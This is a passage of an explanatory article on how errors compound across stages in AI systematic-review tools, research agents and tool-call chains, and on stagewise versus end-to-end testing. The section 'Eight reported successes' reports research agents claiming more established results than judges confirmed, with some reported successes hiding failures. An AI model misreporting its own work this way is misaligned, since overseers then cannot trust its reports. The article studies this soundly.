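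Ranking death first doesn't guarantee that a difference in deaths will show up in the combined score. In *Intensive glycemic control and kidney disease risk*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2025) reanalysed ACCORD with death ranked first, then kidney failure and measures of declining kidney function. Deaths were more common with intensive treatment (hazard ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.38), but the win odds were 1.03 (0.99 to 1.07), where 1 means no difference. Only 622 of the 9,848 patients died, so deaths could decide at most about one in eight of the comparisons between pairs of patients. Most other pairs depended on kidney function. The analysis also excluded 355 patients with fewer than two follow-up kidney tests, probably including some who died early.

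For the most serious errors, a separate limit may work better than any combined score. A company could decide in advance not to use any agent that wrongly refuses more than 1 in 100 valid claims, then compare the remaining agents on everything else. ACCORD's safety committee similarly monitored deaths separately, and stopped the treatment while the composite result was still slightly in its favour.

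## Automated systematic reviews: errors that pass from screening to conclusions

Medical guidelines usually rest on a systematic review rather than a single trial like ACCORD. In a systematic review, researchers try to find every study of a question and combine the results. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes how a team searches databases, screens every record against fixed criteria, extracts data from the studies that qualify, judges the quality of those studies and pools their results, a step called meta-analysis.

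Screeners decide which studies to include before anyone extracts data. If they exclude an eligible study, it is left out of every later step. If they include an ineligible study, its numbers go into the pooled result.

### Three tests of otto-SR

otto-SR is a system of language models that automates screening, data extraction and the assessment of each study's risk of bias (how likely its design or conduct is to have distorted its result). The latest version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a separate test of each step, and compares the first two with graduate-level human researchers.

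| | Screening | Data extraction | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 96.7% sensitivity, 97.9% specificity | 93.1% accuracy | Agreement of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.74 on three checklists |
| Human researchers | 81.7% sensitivity, 98.1% specificity | 79.7% accuracy | No comparison |
| Denominator | 32,357 citations from five reviews | 4,495 data points from 495 studies in seven reviews | 345 studies from 12 reviews |
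| Source of the inputs | Records the original reviewers had screened | Studies in the original reviews | Studies in the original reviews |

*Sensitivity* is the share of eligible studies that screening keeps, and *specificity* is the share of ineligible records that it rejects. The agreement scores are corrected for chance, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement.

The extraction and risk-of-bias results measure reference-input accuracy, because people had already chosen the studies. Even the screening test starts after a human search, so none of the three denominators includes studies that the search missed. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) tested a different system, starting from the search, and that system recovered five of the seven studies in a human meta-analysis. Its search missed one of the other two, and it couldn't readily get the PDF of the second.

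The reference answers also differ between steps. For extraction and risk of bias, blinded adjudicators rechecked the original reviewers' work. For screening, the reference was the original reviewers' decisions after reading the full texts. If otto-SR kept an eligible study that the reviewers had overlooked, this counted as an error, and if it overlooked the study too, this counted as correct. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a rival system, reports that the evaluation of otto-SR used a language model as a judge.

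High agreement with human annotators on risk of bias can hide mistakes about the few studies that matter most. In *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), the coding agent Codex CLI agreed with annotators on 68% of judgments about particular kinds of bias but identified only 31% of the high-risk cases.

If the screening and extraction rates carry over to new reviews and errors at the two steps are independent, the chance that otto-SR both finds an eligible study and extracts a given data point from it correctly is

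0.967 × 0.931 = 90.0%

Human researchers would both find an eligible study and extract a given data point correctly 0.817 × 0.797 = 65.1% of the time, well below otto-SR's 90.0%. But a meta-analysis usually needs several data points from each study. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, it needs the number of deaths and the number of patients in both groups. If extraction errors are independent, otto-SR gets all four numbers right in 0.931⁴ = 75.1% of studies. Counting the eligible studies it misses lowers this to 72.6%. If the errors cluster in the same studies, the final figure could be as high as 90.0%.

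These rates also don't describe today's best models. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the system used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, and its developers hadn't released it publicly as of 2026.

### False inclusions when eligible studies are rare

A specificity of 97.9% means that otto-SR wrongly keeps 2.1% of ineligible records. At that rate, it would wrongly keep about 3,070 of the 146,276 citations from the 12 Cochrane reviews in its final test. The system found 114 eligible studies there, so false inclusions would outnumber eligible studies by more than 25 to 1.

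*Precision* is the share of the records a screener keeps that are in fact eligible:

precision = (sensitivity × eligible) ÷ (sensitivity × eligible + (1 − specificity) × ineligible)

It depends heavily on how rare eligible studies are. The table applies otto-SR's two rates to the Cochrane citations and to two reviews from *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*.

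| | Records | Eligible | Eligible and kept | Ineligible but kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of economic evaluations | 485 | 70 | 68 | 9 | 89% |
| Review of a treatment | 3,966 | 20 | 19 | 83 | 19% |
| Twelve Cochrane reviews | 146,276 | 114 | 110 | 3,069 | 3.5% |

*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* shows the same drop on real search results. Precision reached 92.7% on a balanced sample of 800 abstracts, but on 119,695 records from replicated searches it was only 0.4% to 9.6% for the best combinations of model and prompt, although sensitivity stayed high.

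Overall accuracy is even less informative when few articles are relevant. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed a software engineering review in which 515 of 9,695 articles were relevant, so rejecting every article would have been 94.7% accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest accuracy of the nine older models tested, 94.4%, but it missed 326 of the relevant articles (63.3%).

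GPT-4o was only 81.7% accurate on the same review but lost 30 relevant articles. It left people 1,743 irrelevant articles to check, compared with 213 for Claude. GPT-4o is the better choice if losing a relevant article is more than about five times as bad as checking an irrelevant one. Madeyski and colleagues use a ratio of ten but acknowledge they have no independent basis for it.

### Two screens in a row

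Reviewers usually screen titles and abstracts first and then read the full text of whatever is left. A study has to pass both screens. When one test follows another like this and their errors are independent, the combined rates are

sensitivity = s₁ × s₂

specificity = 1 − (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities of the two tests and c₁ and c₂ their specificities. Sensitivity falls because an eligible study has two chances to be lost, while specificity rises because an ineligible one has to fool both tests.

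The same formulas apply when two screeners read each record and both must accept it. A team can also keep a record if *either* screener accepts it, which loses fewer studies but lets more ineligible records through. Suppose a search finds 100 eligible studies and 9,900 ineligible records, and each screener has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%:

| | Eligible studies kept | Ineligible records kept |
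|---|---|---|
| One screener | 95 | 990 |
| Both must accept, independent errors | 90 | 99 |
| Either may accept, independent errors | nearly 100 | 1,881 |
| Either rule, identical errors | 95 | 990 |

If two screeners always make the same mistakes, the second adds nothing, whether a record needs acceptance from both or from only one. If they share only some mistakes, the results fall between those of a single screener and those of two independent screeners. When both must accept, shared errors keep a few eligible studies that would otherwise be lost but let many more ineligible records through. Shared errors do more harm when either may accept, because the second screener misses the same eligible studies as the first.

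Two copies of the same model are likely to share many mistakes. Xie and colleagues' system, MetaRigor, screens titles and abstracts with two models and keeps a record only if both accept it. Judging by the published percentages, 25 records were eligible. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept all 25, along with 168 ineligible records. Replacing one copy with GPT-5.6 Luna cut the ineligible records to 22 but lost one eligible record.

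Two copies of Luna also lost only one eligible record and kept 28 ineligible ones, so most of the improvement came from Luna being a stricter screener rather than from mixing models. Mixing models saved people from checking six more records, but 25 eligible records are too few to show whether mixing affects sensitivity.

### When nobody checks the rejected records

To measure sensitivity, testers need to know how many eligible studies a system rejected. Checking every rejected record would defeat much of the purpose of automation, so testers are tempted to check mainly the records that the system kept. Doing so causes *verification bias*. Medicine has the same problem when doctors biopsy mostly patients whose screening test was positive. Cancers that the test missed are then rarely found, so the test seems to miss fewer than it does.

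In 1983 Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction. Testers check a random sample of the rejected cases and scale up what they find. Suppose a system keeps 400 of 10,000 records and rejects the other 9,600. People check all 400, plus a random tenth of the rejected ones:

| | Eligible among those checked | Ineligible among those checked | Eligible, scaled up | Ineligible, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
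| Kept (400, all checked) | 80 | 320 | 80 | 320 |
| Rejected (9,600, of which 960 checked) | 2 | 958 | 20 | 9,580 |

The checked records alone give a sensitivity of 80/82 = 97.6%, but the corrected figure is 80/100 = 80%. The correction raises specificity from 958/1,278 = 75.0% to 9,580/9,900 = 96.8%, because the checked records include too few of the correct rejections.

The correction assumes that eligible and ineligible rejected records are equally likely to be checked. If people check the records that look most relevant, the correction will overestimate the number of missed studies. Testers who record how relevant each record looks can apply the correction separately at each level of relevance. The result is also imprecise when eligible studies are rare. The estimate of 20 missed studies rests on two records, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 72, which corresponds to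 a sensitivity between 53% and 97%.

### Twelve Cochrane reviews from start to finish

In its final test, otto-SR reproduced and updated the main analysis of each of 12 Cochrane reviews. The later steps used otto-SR's own screening decisions, so this test could reveal errors that the separate tests of each step excluded by design.

otto-SR wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review, with an interquartile range of 0 to 0.25. By the usual way of calculating quartiles, this means that nine reviews lost no studies and three lost at least one. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 for the original authors. When researchers redid the meta-analyses, results became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one.

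These good results partly address the worry about chained figures. If screening had become much less accurate on new reviews, otto-SR would probably have wrongly excluded more studies. The extra studies it found also suggest that the human process is a weak benchmark. The original reviews found at most 56% as many eligible studies as otto-SR, although some of the extra studies may have been published after those reviews.

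But two reviewers checked every discrepancy, and the meta-analyses used otto-SR's screening and extraction results only after dual human review. The pooled results therefore show what otto-SR and its human checkers achieved together. Cao's *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a conference abstract from May 2026, credits the changed findings to otto-SR without mentioning the human check, and calls otto-SR's performance superhuman. It also reports that the 12 reviews took two days in total. If there were anywhere near the 3,070 false inclusions implied by the earlier specificity, removing them would have been a substantial part of the work.

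Checking only discrepancies can also cause verification bias. If otto-SR and the original authors both rejected an eligible study, nobody looked at it again. The count of wrongly excluded studies can therefore include only studies that the original authors had found. A random sample of the records both had rejected could reveal others, but it would have to be large. If 30 eligible studies were among roughly 143,000 such records, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about four times in five.

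Twelve reviews is also a small sample for estimating an end-to-end success rate. Even if otto-SR had reached the right conclusion in all 12 without help, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would extend down to about 74%.

### How much one missed study matters

The reviews that lost a study didn't necessarily reach a wrong conclusion. A meta-analysis gives precise studies more influence than imprecise ones. In the simplest method, each study's weight is 1 divided by the variance of its result, and the pooled estimate is the weighted average. If a review misses a study that should have had a share *h* of the total weight, the estimate shifts by

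h/(1 − h) × (pooled estimate − that study's result)

A missed study therefore does the most harm when it has a large weight and an unusual result. Suppose five trials test a blood pressure drug. One large trial has 60% of the weight and finds a reduction of 1 mmHg, and four small trials each have 10% of the weight and find a reduction of 5 mmHg. The pooled estimate has a standard error of 1 mmHg.

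| | Pooled reduction in mmHg (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| No errors | 2.6 (0.6 to 4.6) |
| A small trial missed | 2.3 (0.3 to 4.4) |
| The large trial missed | 5.0 (1.9 to 8.1) |
| A small trial's result recorded as 2 too low | 2.4 (0.4 to 4.4) |
| The large trial's result recorded as 2 too low | 1.4 (−0.6 to 3.4) |

Missing any one trial gives the same sensitivity, 80%. But missing a small trial hardly matters, while missing the large one nearly doubles the apparent benefit. Similarly, an extraction error of the same size leaves the result significant in a small trial and makes it non-significant in the large one. (Some meta-analyses use a method that gives trials more equal weights, which would make the large trial less dominant.)

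The otto-SR test counted how many results gained or lost significance, but that count would not detect the error in this example. A review that misses the large trial still finds a significant benefit, even though its estimate is badly wrong.

The effect of missing a study depends on more than its weight. Madeyski and colleagues point out that missing a rigorous study matters more than missing a seriously flawed one. It also matters whether the missed studies have something in common. Missing studies at random mostly makes the pooled estimate less precise. But if a system tends to miss studies with disappointing results, perhaps because they're published where it can't get the full text, the estimate becomes biased, and adding more reviews won't remove the bias.

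Xie and colleagues traced several real errors through to final reports. One review needed deaths within 90 days from SELECT2, a trial of surgical clot removal after a stroke. The correct figures were 68 deaths among 177 patients who had the procedure and 71 among 171 who did not. OpenHands CLI, another general-purpose agent, instead used deaths in hospital (42 of 178 and 44 of 174). Both sets of numbers are in the trial report, so checking that the numbers appear in the source would not catch the error.

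The ratio of the two death rates is 0.93 at both time points, so the mistake would hardly change a pooled risk ratio, though it would give the trial less weight. It would matter more to a patient who wanted to know the risk of dying with the procedure, which is 38% at 90 days but only 24% by the time patients leave hospital.

In another trial, the *meta-pipe* system recorded 58 patients with a very poor outcome in the treated group instead of 36. If the other numbers are right, this makes the risk ratio 1.6 times its correct value. The error passed into the statistical calculations and the material for the manuscript. Missing data can also affect later steps. For one outcome, Codex CLI delivered results from only one of six studies, so the risk-of-bias step never assessed the other five and there were too few studies to pool.

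### Tests by people who didn't build the system

Running every step on the system's own outputs is hard. Xie and colleagues ran four systems this way on seven reviews, but only from data extraction onward, and they gave every system the same studies. The best system, their own MetaRigor, got 1,539 of 2,133 facts right (72%). Starting after screening was sensible, because systems that did their own screening would have ended up with different sets of studies, and their reports would have been hard to score against one answer key. But it means the results don't reflect screening errors.

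The tools' developers also run most of the evaluations. Knowledgespeak, a trade publication, reports that Cochrane gave this as one reason for launching its own study, called CESAR. Gartlehner writes in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods* that CESAR's review teams will update 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews and compare human work with partly and fully automated work on abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction.

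Cochrane received 48 submissions, shortlisted nine tools and chose two, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, with which he is affiliated, has invested in Nested Knowledge. otto-SR was shortlisted but not chosen, so CESAR won't show how well it works. Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026.

CESAR will stop testing a tool that falls short of limits based partly on a survey of what users expect. For data extraction, a tool fails if its sensitivity is below 90%, or if the upper end of the confidence interval is below 98%. otto-SR's 93.1% is a measure of accuracy, which isn't quite the same as sensitivity. If it were treated as sensitivity, otto-SR would pass the first test but fail the second, because the upper end of its interval would be about 94%. The human researchers compared with otto-SR, at 79.7%, would fail both.

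Those limits may therefore require more accuracy from AI than people achieve. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 15% of the data items people extract for systematic reviews contain errors, most of them minor, such as rounding mistakes. CESAR allows for this by grading errors. A *major* error could lead to a wrong conclusion if uncorrected, and a tool fails if more than 3% of the data it extracts contain major errors.

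The study still treats each review task as a separate unit, so it won't directly give the share of whole reviews that an unassisted tool gets right. But its researchers also plan to trace how errors affect the meta-analyses and the ratings of the certainty of the evidence. With those results, a review team could distinguish a tool that often makes harmless rounding errors from one that occasionally misses the largest trial.

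## Research agents: each stage tested alone and the whole project tested at once

Some agents do more than review published studies. They plan a new study, run the experiments and write the paper. Developers can test such an agent one stage at a time or on a whole project.

Developers of chat systems faced the same choice years earlier between testing each stage alone and testing the whole system. A program that books restaurants or trains by chat has to record what the user wants, decide what to do next and write a reply. Researchers often gave the program the correct record and tested only the later steps. This measures reference-input accuracy. *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues, 2020) compares its system, SimpleTOD, with a rival called DAMD under both kinds of test. The success rate is how often a system gave users all the details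 they asked for.

| What testers supplied | DAMD | SimpleTOD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct request and correct action | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| Correct request only | 77.9% | 72.8% |
| Neither | 60.4% | 63.4% |

DAMD did better when the systems were given correct inputs, and SimpleTOD did better when they had to generate their own. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues concluded that "only end-to-end evaluation accurately describes the performance of a full system". That conclusion favored their own system, SimpleTOD, which won the end-to-end test. Even the last row of the table isn't fully end to end, because both systems still received the correct database results. SimpleTOD's success rate was 70.1% when it ignored the database.

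A better first step didn't guarantee a better system either. On a corrected version of the same conversations, a larger SimpleTOD model recorded the request perfectly 55.8% of the time, compared with 54.5% for a smaller one. But the larger model's success rate was lower, at 61.7% compared with 70.5%.

### Seven stages and two ways to run them

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchFlow-Eval*, ran both kinds of test on research agents. Their main project comes from a published paper about SPINT, a program that works out movements from electrical activity recorded in the brain. SPINT is meant to keep working in new recording sessions, when the electrodes pick up different neurons. The agent gets a short research brief, the data, a graphics processor and up to 72 hours, but not the paper. It goes through seven stages:

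1. literature review
2. research claims, each with a criterion for success
3. method design
4. experiment planning
5. experimental execution, which means writing the code and running the experiments
6. results analysis
7. paper writing

In an end-to-end run, the agent does all seven stages in order, building on its own earlier work. In a *stagewise* run, the agent does each stage separately, starting from documents that give the published paper's version of every earlier stage. At stage 5, for example, it receives the paper's claims, method and experiment plan, however good or bad its own were.

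The judge scores every stage out of 100, using a rubric of 99 items, each rated from 0 to 4. Execution counts for 50% of the overall score, the four stages before it for 30%, and the two after it for 20%. The judge also decides whether the agent's evidence meets the criteria for ten required claims from the paper. Four are about the method (for example, that listing the neurons in a different order doesn't change the output), and six are about results (for example, that the program beats every baseline on all three subjects).

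Jiang and colleagues tested nine systems end to end and ran each twice. Two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, judged every run, so each system has four evaluations.

### How much correct inputs helped

Three general-purpose coding agents also did stagewise runs: Codex from OpenAI, Claude Code from Anthropic and Kimi Code from Moonshot AI. The table gives the mean of the four evaluations.

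| | Overall, end to end | Overall, stagewise | Gain | Execution, end to end | Execution, stagewise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 45.0 | 66.3 | 21.3 | 40.5 | 60.0 | 19.5 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 57.2 | 73.9 | 16.7 | 52.5 | 83.9 | 31.4 |
| Kimi Code (K3) | 59.5 | 71.7 | 12.2 | 57.9 | 76.8 | 18.9 |

Every agent scored 5.0 to 33.4 points higher overall with correct inputs, in every run and under both judges. Execution accounts for nearly all of Claude Code's gain. Its execution score rose by 31.4 points and counts for half of the overall score, so it contributed 15.7 of the 16.7 points gained. Of the three agents, Claude Code had the highest stagewise score and Kimi Code had the highest end-to-end score, but the differences of about two points are small compared with the variation between runs.

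The gap is wider for the required claims. In the first run, according to Opus 5, the three agents met 22 of 30 claims with correct inputs and 5 of 30 without. On the claims about results, they met 10 of 18 with correct inputs and none without. Over all four evaluations, they met 70 of 120 claims with correct inputs and 23 of 120 without.

In the first of four evaluations, the nine systems together met 14 of 90 required claims end to end, and no system met more than four of its ten. Thirteen of the 14 were about the method. The totals in the other three evaluations were 16, 5 and 9. The best system, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, averaged 70.6 points overall but met only 4, 3, 0 and 3 of its ten claims in the four evaluations.

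An early failure can lower the scores for later stages. AutoResearchClaw, which follows its own research workflow, failed at the same point in both runs, first because the program lacked a piece of software it needed and then because it misidentified a dataset. It scored 65.6 for method design but zero for both analysis and writing.

### Eight reported successes

The agents logged the claims they judged to be established. In the first run, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported eight successes, but Opus 5 confirmed only three of Sol's and four of Astra's. ARIS and Orchestra, two versions of Codex with added research skills, also reported eight each, but only one success was confirmed per agent. Some agents reported too few successes, such as Kimi Code, which listed two but had three.

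Part of the discrepancy arises because an agent working end to end writes its own claims and never sees the ten required ones. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested how well its program worked after losing neurons, but it kept 70% of them, while the required claim is about keeping 20%. The success it reported may have been accurate for that easier test.

Other reported successes hid failures. On one of the three subjects, GPT-5.6 Sol's program did worse than a baseline the agent itself had chosen. With very little calibration data, it did worse than a trivial prediction on two subjects. Further attempts rarely established a claim that had failed at first. Over six attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol improved its program from predicting 49% of the variation in one subject's muscle activity to predicting 54%, but still didn't meet the criterion. DeepScientist, another purpose-built research system, made 34 attempts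 in its first run without establishing any required claim.

### What the gap between the two modes measures

Jiang and colleagues compare the two modes to separate an agent's failures at one stage from errors inherited from earlier stages. Stagewise runs remove inherited errors, but they also change other things that can raise the score.

The supplied inputs contain hints. From stage 3 onward, they include the ten required claims and their success criteria, so the agent knows what the judge will look for. Even the supplied literature review has a table linking each gap in earlier research to a claim. An agent working end to end can lose marks for a sensible experiment that differs from the published one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric may undervalue valid alternatives.

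The pattern of gains fits this explanation. In the first run, according to Opus 5, correct inputs raised the three agents' average score for running their code properly by 9 points, and their average score for whether the results supported the required claims by 44 points. But a better experiment plan could produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from hints.

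The rubric creates part of the gap in results analysis. If an experiment fails to support a claim, the agent can get at most 3 out of 4 for analysing it, however good the analysis is. In a stagewise run, the agent analyses the published results, so its own failed experiments can't lower its marks.

Stagewise runs also give each stage a fresh start and its own time limit. In the first run, Codex with GPT-5.5 spent 18 minutes on the whole project end to end, but a total of 73 minutes when it did the stages separately. The literature review comes first and starts from the same brief in both modes, so earlier stages can't explain a difference in its scores. Codex still scored 13 points higher on it in stagewise runs. Claude Code scored 3 points higher and Kimi Code about 4 points lower, differences that could easily be chance. At least for Codex, then, some of the 21.3-point gain probably came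 from something other than better inputs.

A third kind of run would help separate these explanations. Testers could give the agent the ten claims and their criteria at the start, then let it design and plan everything itself. The remaining gap between this run and a stagewise one would be a better estimate of the effect of the agent's own design and planning errors. It wouldn't show which stage caused the gap, because a stagewise run replaces all the earlier stages at once, but testers could find out by replacing them one at a time.

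### Two papers, two runs and two judges

The two judges ranked the nine systems almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98) but often disagreed about how good the work was. For the second run of Codex with GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5 gave an overall score of 92.3 and GPT-6 Astra gave 63.5.

Opus 5's scores for that run also conflicted with its verdicts. It gave all ten required claims full marks for results, which the rubric allows only when a claim meets its criterion, but in its separate verdicts it judged that only three did. There was a similar conflict in its grading of Claude Code's second end-to-end run, which produced the smallest gain, 5.0 points. If the verdicts are right, the end-to-end score was too high and the true gain was larger.

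Jiang and colleagues repeated the study with a second paper, on a small model for forecasting time series. In the first run, judged by Opus 5 alone, correct inputs raised the overall score by 9.0 points for Codex, 33.5 for Claude Code and 33.4 for Kimi Code. Eight systems working end to end met 25 of 88 required claims.

This time Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model that Jiang and colleagues ran in both modes. It had the smallest gain, from 75.6 to 84.6, and it met more claims on its own (all 11) than with correct inputs (9). Stronger models might therefore depend less on supplied inputs. But GPT-6 Astra, which is newer still, met none of the 11 claims when working end to end, so a single run is weak evidence about either model.

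Both projects are in machine learning, and both source papers were public. The agents couldn't look the papers up, but the papers may have been in their models' training data, which could raise scores in either mode.

### Instructions that nobody wrote

A smaller experiment changed the input from just one upstream step. *Notes2Skills* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns scientists' lab notebooks into instructions for an agent. A language model first picks out *directives*, the statements in the notes that should affect later data processing, and labels each one as a fact, a judgment or a suggestion. A fixed program then compiles the directives into a document. The agent uses it to decide what to do with each file of instrument readings, such as keeping it, cutting it short or flagging it for human review.

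In the main test, the document contained directives that people had checked. Liu and colleagues then replaced them with directives that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had extracted by itself. Recall is the share of real directives that the model found, and precision is the share of extracted directives that were real.

| Lab session | Files | Right with human-checked directives | Right with model-made directives | Recall | Precision |
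|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation-A | 17 | 15 (88.2%) | 14 (82.4%) | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Saturation-B | 22 | 22 (100%) | 15 (68.2%) | 100% | 34.8% |
| Step-drop | 9 | 7 (77.8%) | 2 (22.2%) | 92.3% | 47.9% |

Recall was higher in the two sessions where accuracy fell most. The model missed few or no directives there, but it treated many ordinary remarks as directives. In Saturation-B, it produced nearly two false directives for every real one. High recall only means that the right instructions are somewhere in the document, so an agent can still follow the wrong ones.

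The compiling step couldn't fix this. Liu and colleagues checked it on 149 directives and found that it preserved every one, along with its label and source. That works well when the directives are correct, but it also preserves false ones. The system checks some of the agent's decisions against the instrument readings, but this didn't make up for the false directives. Nobody removed them beforehand, whereas people had removed otto-SR's false inclusions.

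The 68.2% for Saturation-B is below the 91% that an agent would have scored by flagging every file for review, since the published rates imply that 20 of the 22 files needed flagging. With model-made directives, the agent handled 15 of those 20 files correctly and neither of the other two.

Liu and colleagues also report results for the extraction step on a separate test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's certainty labels scored 0.83 out of 1 on passages where both the model and the human annotators had found a directive. The model got the whole answer right, including the type of directive, on only 52% of all passages with a usable response.

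The size of the drop is uncertain because the test used 48 files from three sessions and a single older model. The test may also favour the human-checked directives, because people worked out the correct action for each file partly from the directives in the notebooks. The supplied input and the answer key therefore share a source, as they do in the stagewise runs.

### 184 missing eyes

An early error can also leave later scores almost unchanged. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from a published study of treatment for an eye disease. They compared its work with the original analysis at five stages: choosing a research question, planning the analysis, selecting which eyes to include, running the statistics and writing up the results. The agent wrote its own analysis plan in nine runs and received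 a plan based on the original study in nine others.

One analysis measured how long an eye took to reach good vision. The original study included 5,978 eyes, but in seven of the nine runs where the agent wrote its own plan, it included only 5,794. Its code used a strict inequality at a cut-off where the original used a non-strict one, like "more than" instead of "at least". The agent made the same mistake in all seven runs, so a tester who relied on agreement between runs would have missed it.

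The error was barely visible in later results. The median time to good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, whether or not the run was missing eyes. Six of the seven affected runs also came close to the original estimate of how much starting vision mattered, a hazard ratio of 1.434 for every five letters on an eye chart. Five of them gave a ratio of 1.075 per letter, which is equivalent to 1.44 per five letters (1.075⁵). Wu and colleagues rated eight written summaries fully satisfactory, and three of those came from affected runs.

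Losing 3% of the eyes therefore had little effect on these results. The loss could matter much more for a question about patients close to the cut-off. A tester who scored only the summaries could not tell that the agent selects the wrong patients.

Supplying the plan mostly fixed the selection of eyes. According to the study's text, every completed run then had the right number, although its table lists one with 5,809. But only four of nine runs got the hazard ratio right with the supplied plan, compared with seven of nine when the agent wrote its own. The supplied plan included an instruction to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model and explained why, but the agent often included it anyway. The samples are small, but they show that a stage's score can be lower with correct inputs than with the agent's own, because a correct input can create new opportunities for error.

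In one run, an error did reach the conclusions when the agent's code reversed the direction of an effect. Its summary confidently described a paradox in which people with better starting vision kept good vision for less time. Wu and colleagues found that the agent copied numbers from its logs into its results accurately in nearly all runs. This check measures whether the text matches the log, so an agent can score well by accurately copying a wrong result.

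### Runs that never reach an answer

Agents can also stop partway through a project. As the first section described, the medical imaging system VERITAS had accuracy up to 15.3 points higher over completed runs than over all runs. The choice of denominator can also change which stage appears weakest.

Stoffl and colleagues score VERITAS's statistics separately from its verdicts. A fixed rule uses the statistics to label each hypothesis as supported, refuted or impossible to settle with so few patients. With open-weight models, 63.4% of these labels were right, compared with 71.4% of verdicts. Stoffl and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is producing correct statistics rather than interpreting them.

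But the sample sizes in the appendix show that the 63.4% for the statistics covers all 590 runs on testable hypotheses, while the 71.4% for verdicts covers only the 486 runs that reached one. Of all 590 runs, 58.8% reached a correct verdict, which is less than the 63.4% for the statistics. With commercial models, verdicts still score higher when all runs are counted, but by less than 6 points instead of 11.

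The pass rates for individual phases are even higher. With commercial models, 98.0% of runs passed the planning phase, 100% passed image analysis and 95.7% passed the statistics phase. Each rate counts only the runs that entered that phase. The checks are also automatic and cover things like whether the output has the right format and uses real data, so a badly chosen analysis can still pass.

Stoffl and colleagues give an example of a badly chosen analysis. One hypothesis, which the data support very strongly, was that brain tumours without a mutation in the IDH gene have larger areas that light up on a contrast scan. In four of five runs, the agents decided at the planning stage to adjust for the tumour's grade, a measure of how aggressive it is. Tumours without the mutation tend to be high-grade, and high-grade tumours light up more, so adjusting for grade removed most of the effect the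 agents were looking for. All four runs completed every phase but reached the wrong verdict.

In the fifth run, the agents wrote valid statistical code but listed an extra variable in the output file. An automatic check then stopped the run. Completed-run accuracy excludes this obvious failure but includes the four runs that gave a wrong answer without any warning.

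## Chains of tool calls: when step rates can be multiplied

Chains of tool calls are easier to score than research projects, which have a few long stages and often leave judges disagreeing about how good the work is. In a tool call, an agent sends a request to an outside program, such as a database or a calculator, and chooses the inputs. If each call has one exact right answer, testers can check every step of every run.

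Noorain and colleagues used such chains to measure each step twice. In their tasks, each tool takes a whole number and returns another, using a formula that the agent never sees. The agent must call one tool if its current number is even and another if it is odd, pass the number to that tool, and then do the same with the result. Each step t gets two scores:

- p_t is the share of calls that are right when testers supply a correct history of earlier calls.
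- g_t is the share that are right when the agent works from its own history, including any mistakes.

The first is reference-input accuracy, measured step by step. The loss caused by earlier mistakes is

L_t = 1 − g_t/p_t

The table gives the results for llama-3.1-8b, a small open-weight model. Each figure is an average over all the steps in chains of that length.

| Calls in the chain | Right after a correct history (p) | Right after the agent's own history (g) | Loss |
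|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 59.2% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 36.5% | 39.1% |
| 6 | 57.2% | 17.9% | 68.6% |
| 8 | 54.3% | 17.4% | 68.0% |

When the history is correct, accuracy falls slowly as chains get longer, which Noorain and colleagues attribute to the growing length of the history. Accuracy falls much faster when the history is the agent's own. With six calls, earlier mistakes reduce the model's accuracy to less than a third of what it would otherwise have been.

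These results shouldn't be applied to the best current agents, because all the models were open-weight and the two with the largest losses were small. A stronger model, qwen3.6-27b, made no errors in 298 steps. Even that result is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1% per step, and a 1% rate would cause about one in ten chains of ten calls to fail.

A low loss can also be misleading, because a mistake on the last step can't affect any later steps. In four-call chains, llama-3.3-70b made seven mistakes, six of them on the last step, and its loss was close to zero. In six-call chains its loss was 19%, though that figure comes from only 12 tasks.

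### Scoring against one fixed path

After an agent's first mistake, none of its later calls counted as right (0 of 869 across all the models). The scoring rule made this almost certain. Suppose an agent holds the number 7 and should call the odd-number tool, which would return 12. It calls the even-number tool by mistake and gets 31. Its best next move is to call the odd-number tool with 31, but the answer key lists the even-number tool with 12. The agent can't work out the 12 because it doesn't know the tools' formulas.

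Matching calls against one fixed path therefore cannot detect recovery. An agent that recovered from 20% of its mistakes and one that never recovered would both score zero.

It also determines g_t in advance. If a call can count as right only when every earlier call was right, then

g_t = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t

This is the chain rule again, so it is exact only if each rate is measured only on runs still on the correct path. If llama-3.1-8b got 57.2% of calls right at every step of a six-call chain, g would fall from 57.2% at the first step to 3.5% at the sixth, averaging 21.5%. The measured average was 17.9%, and with 65 tasks the difference could be chance. So the 17.9% is much higher than the share of six-call tasks the model is likely to complete.

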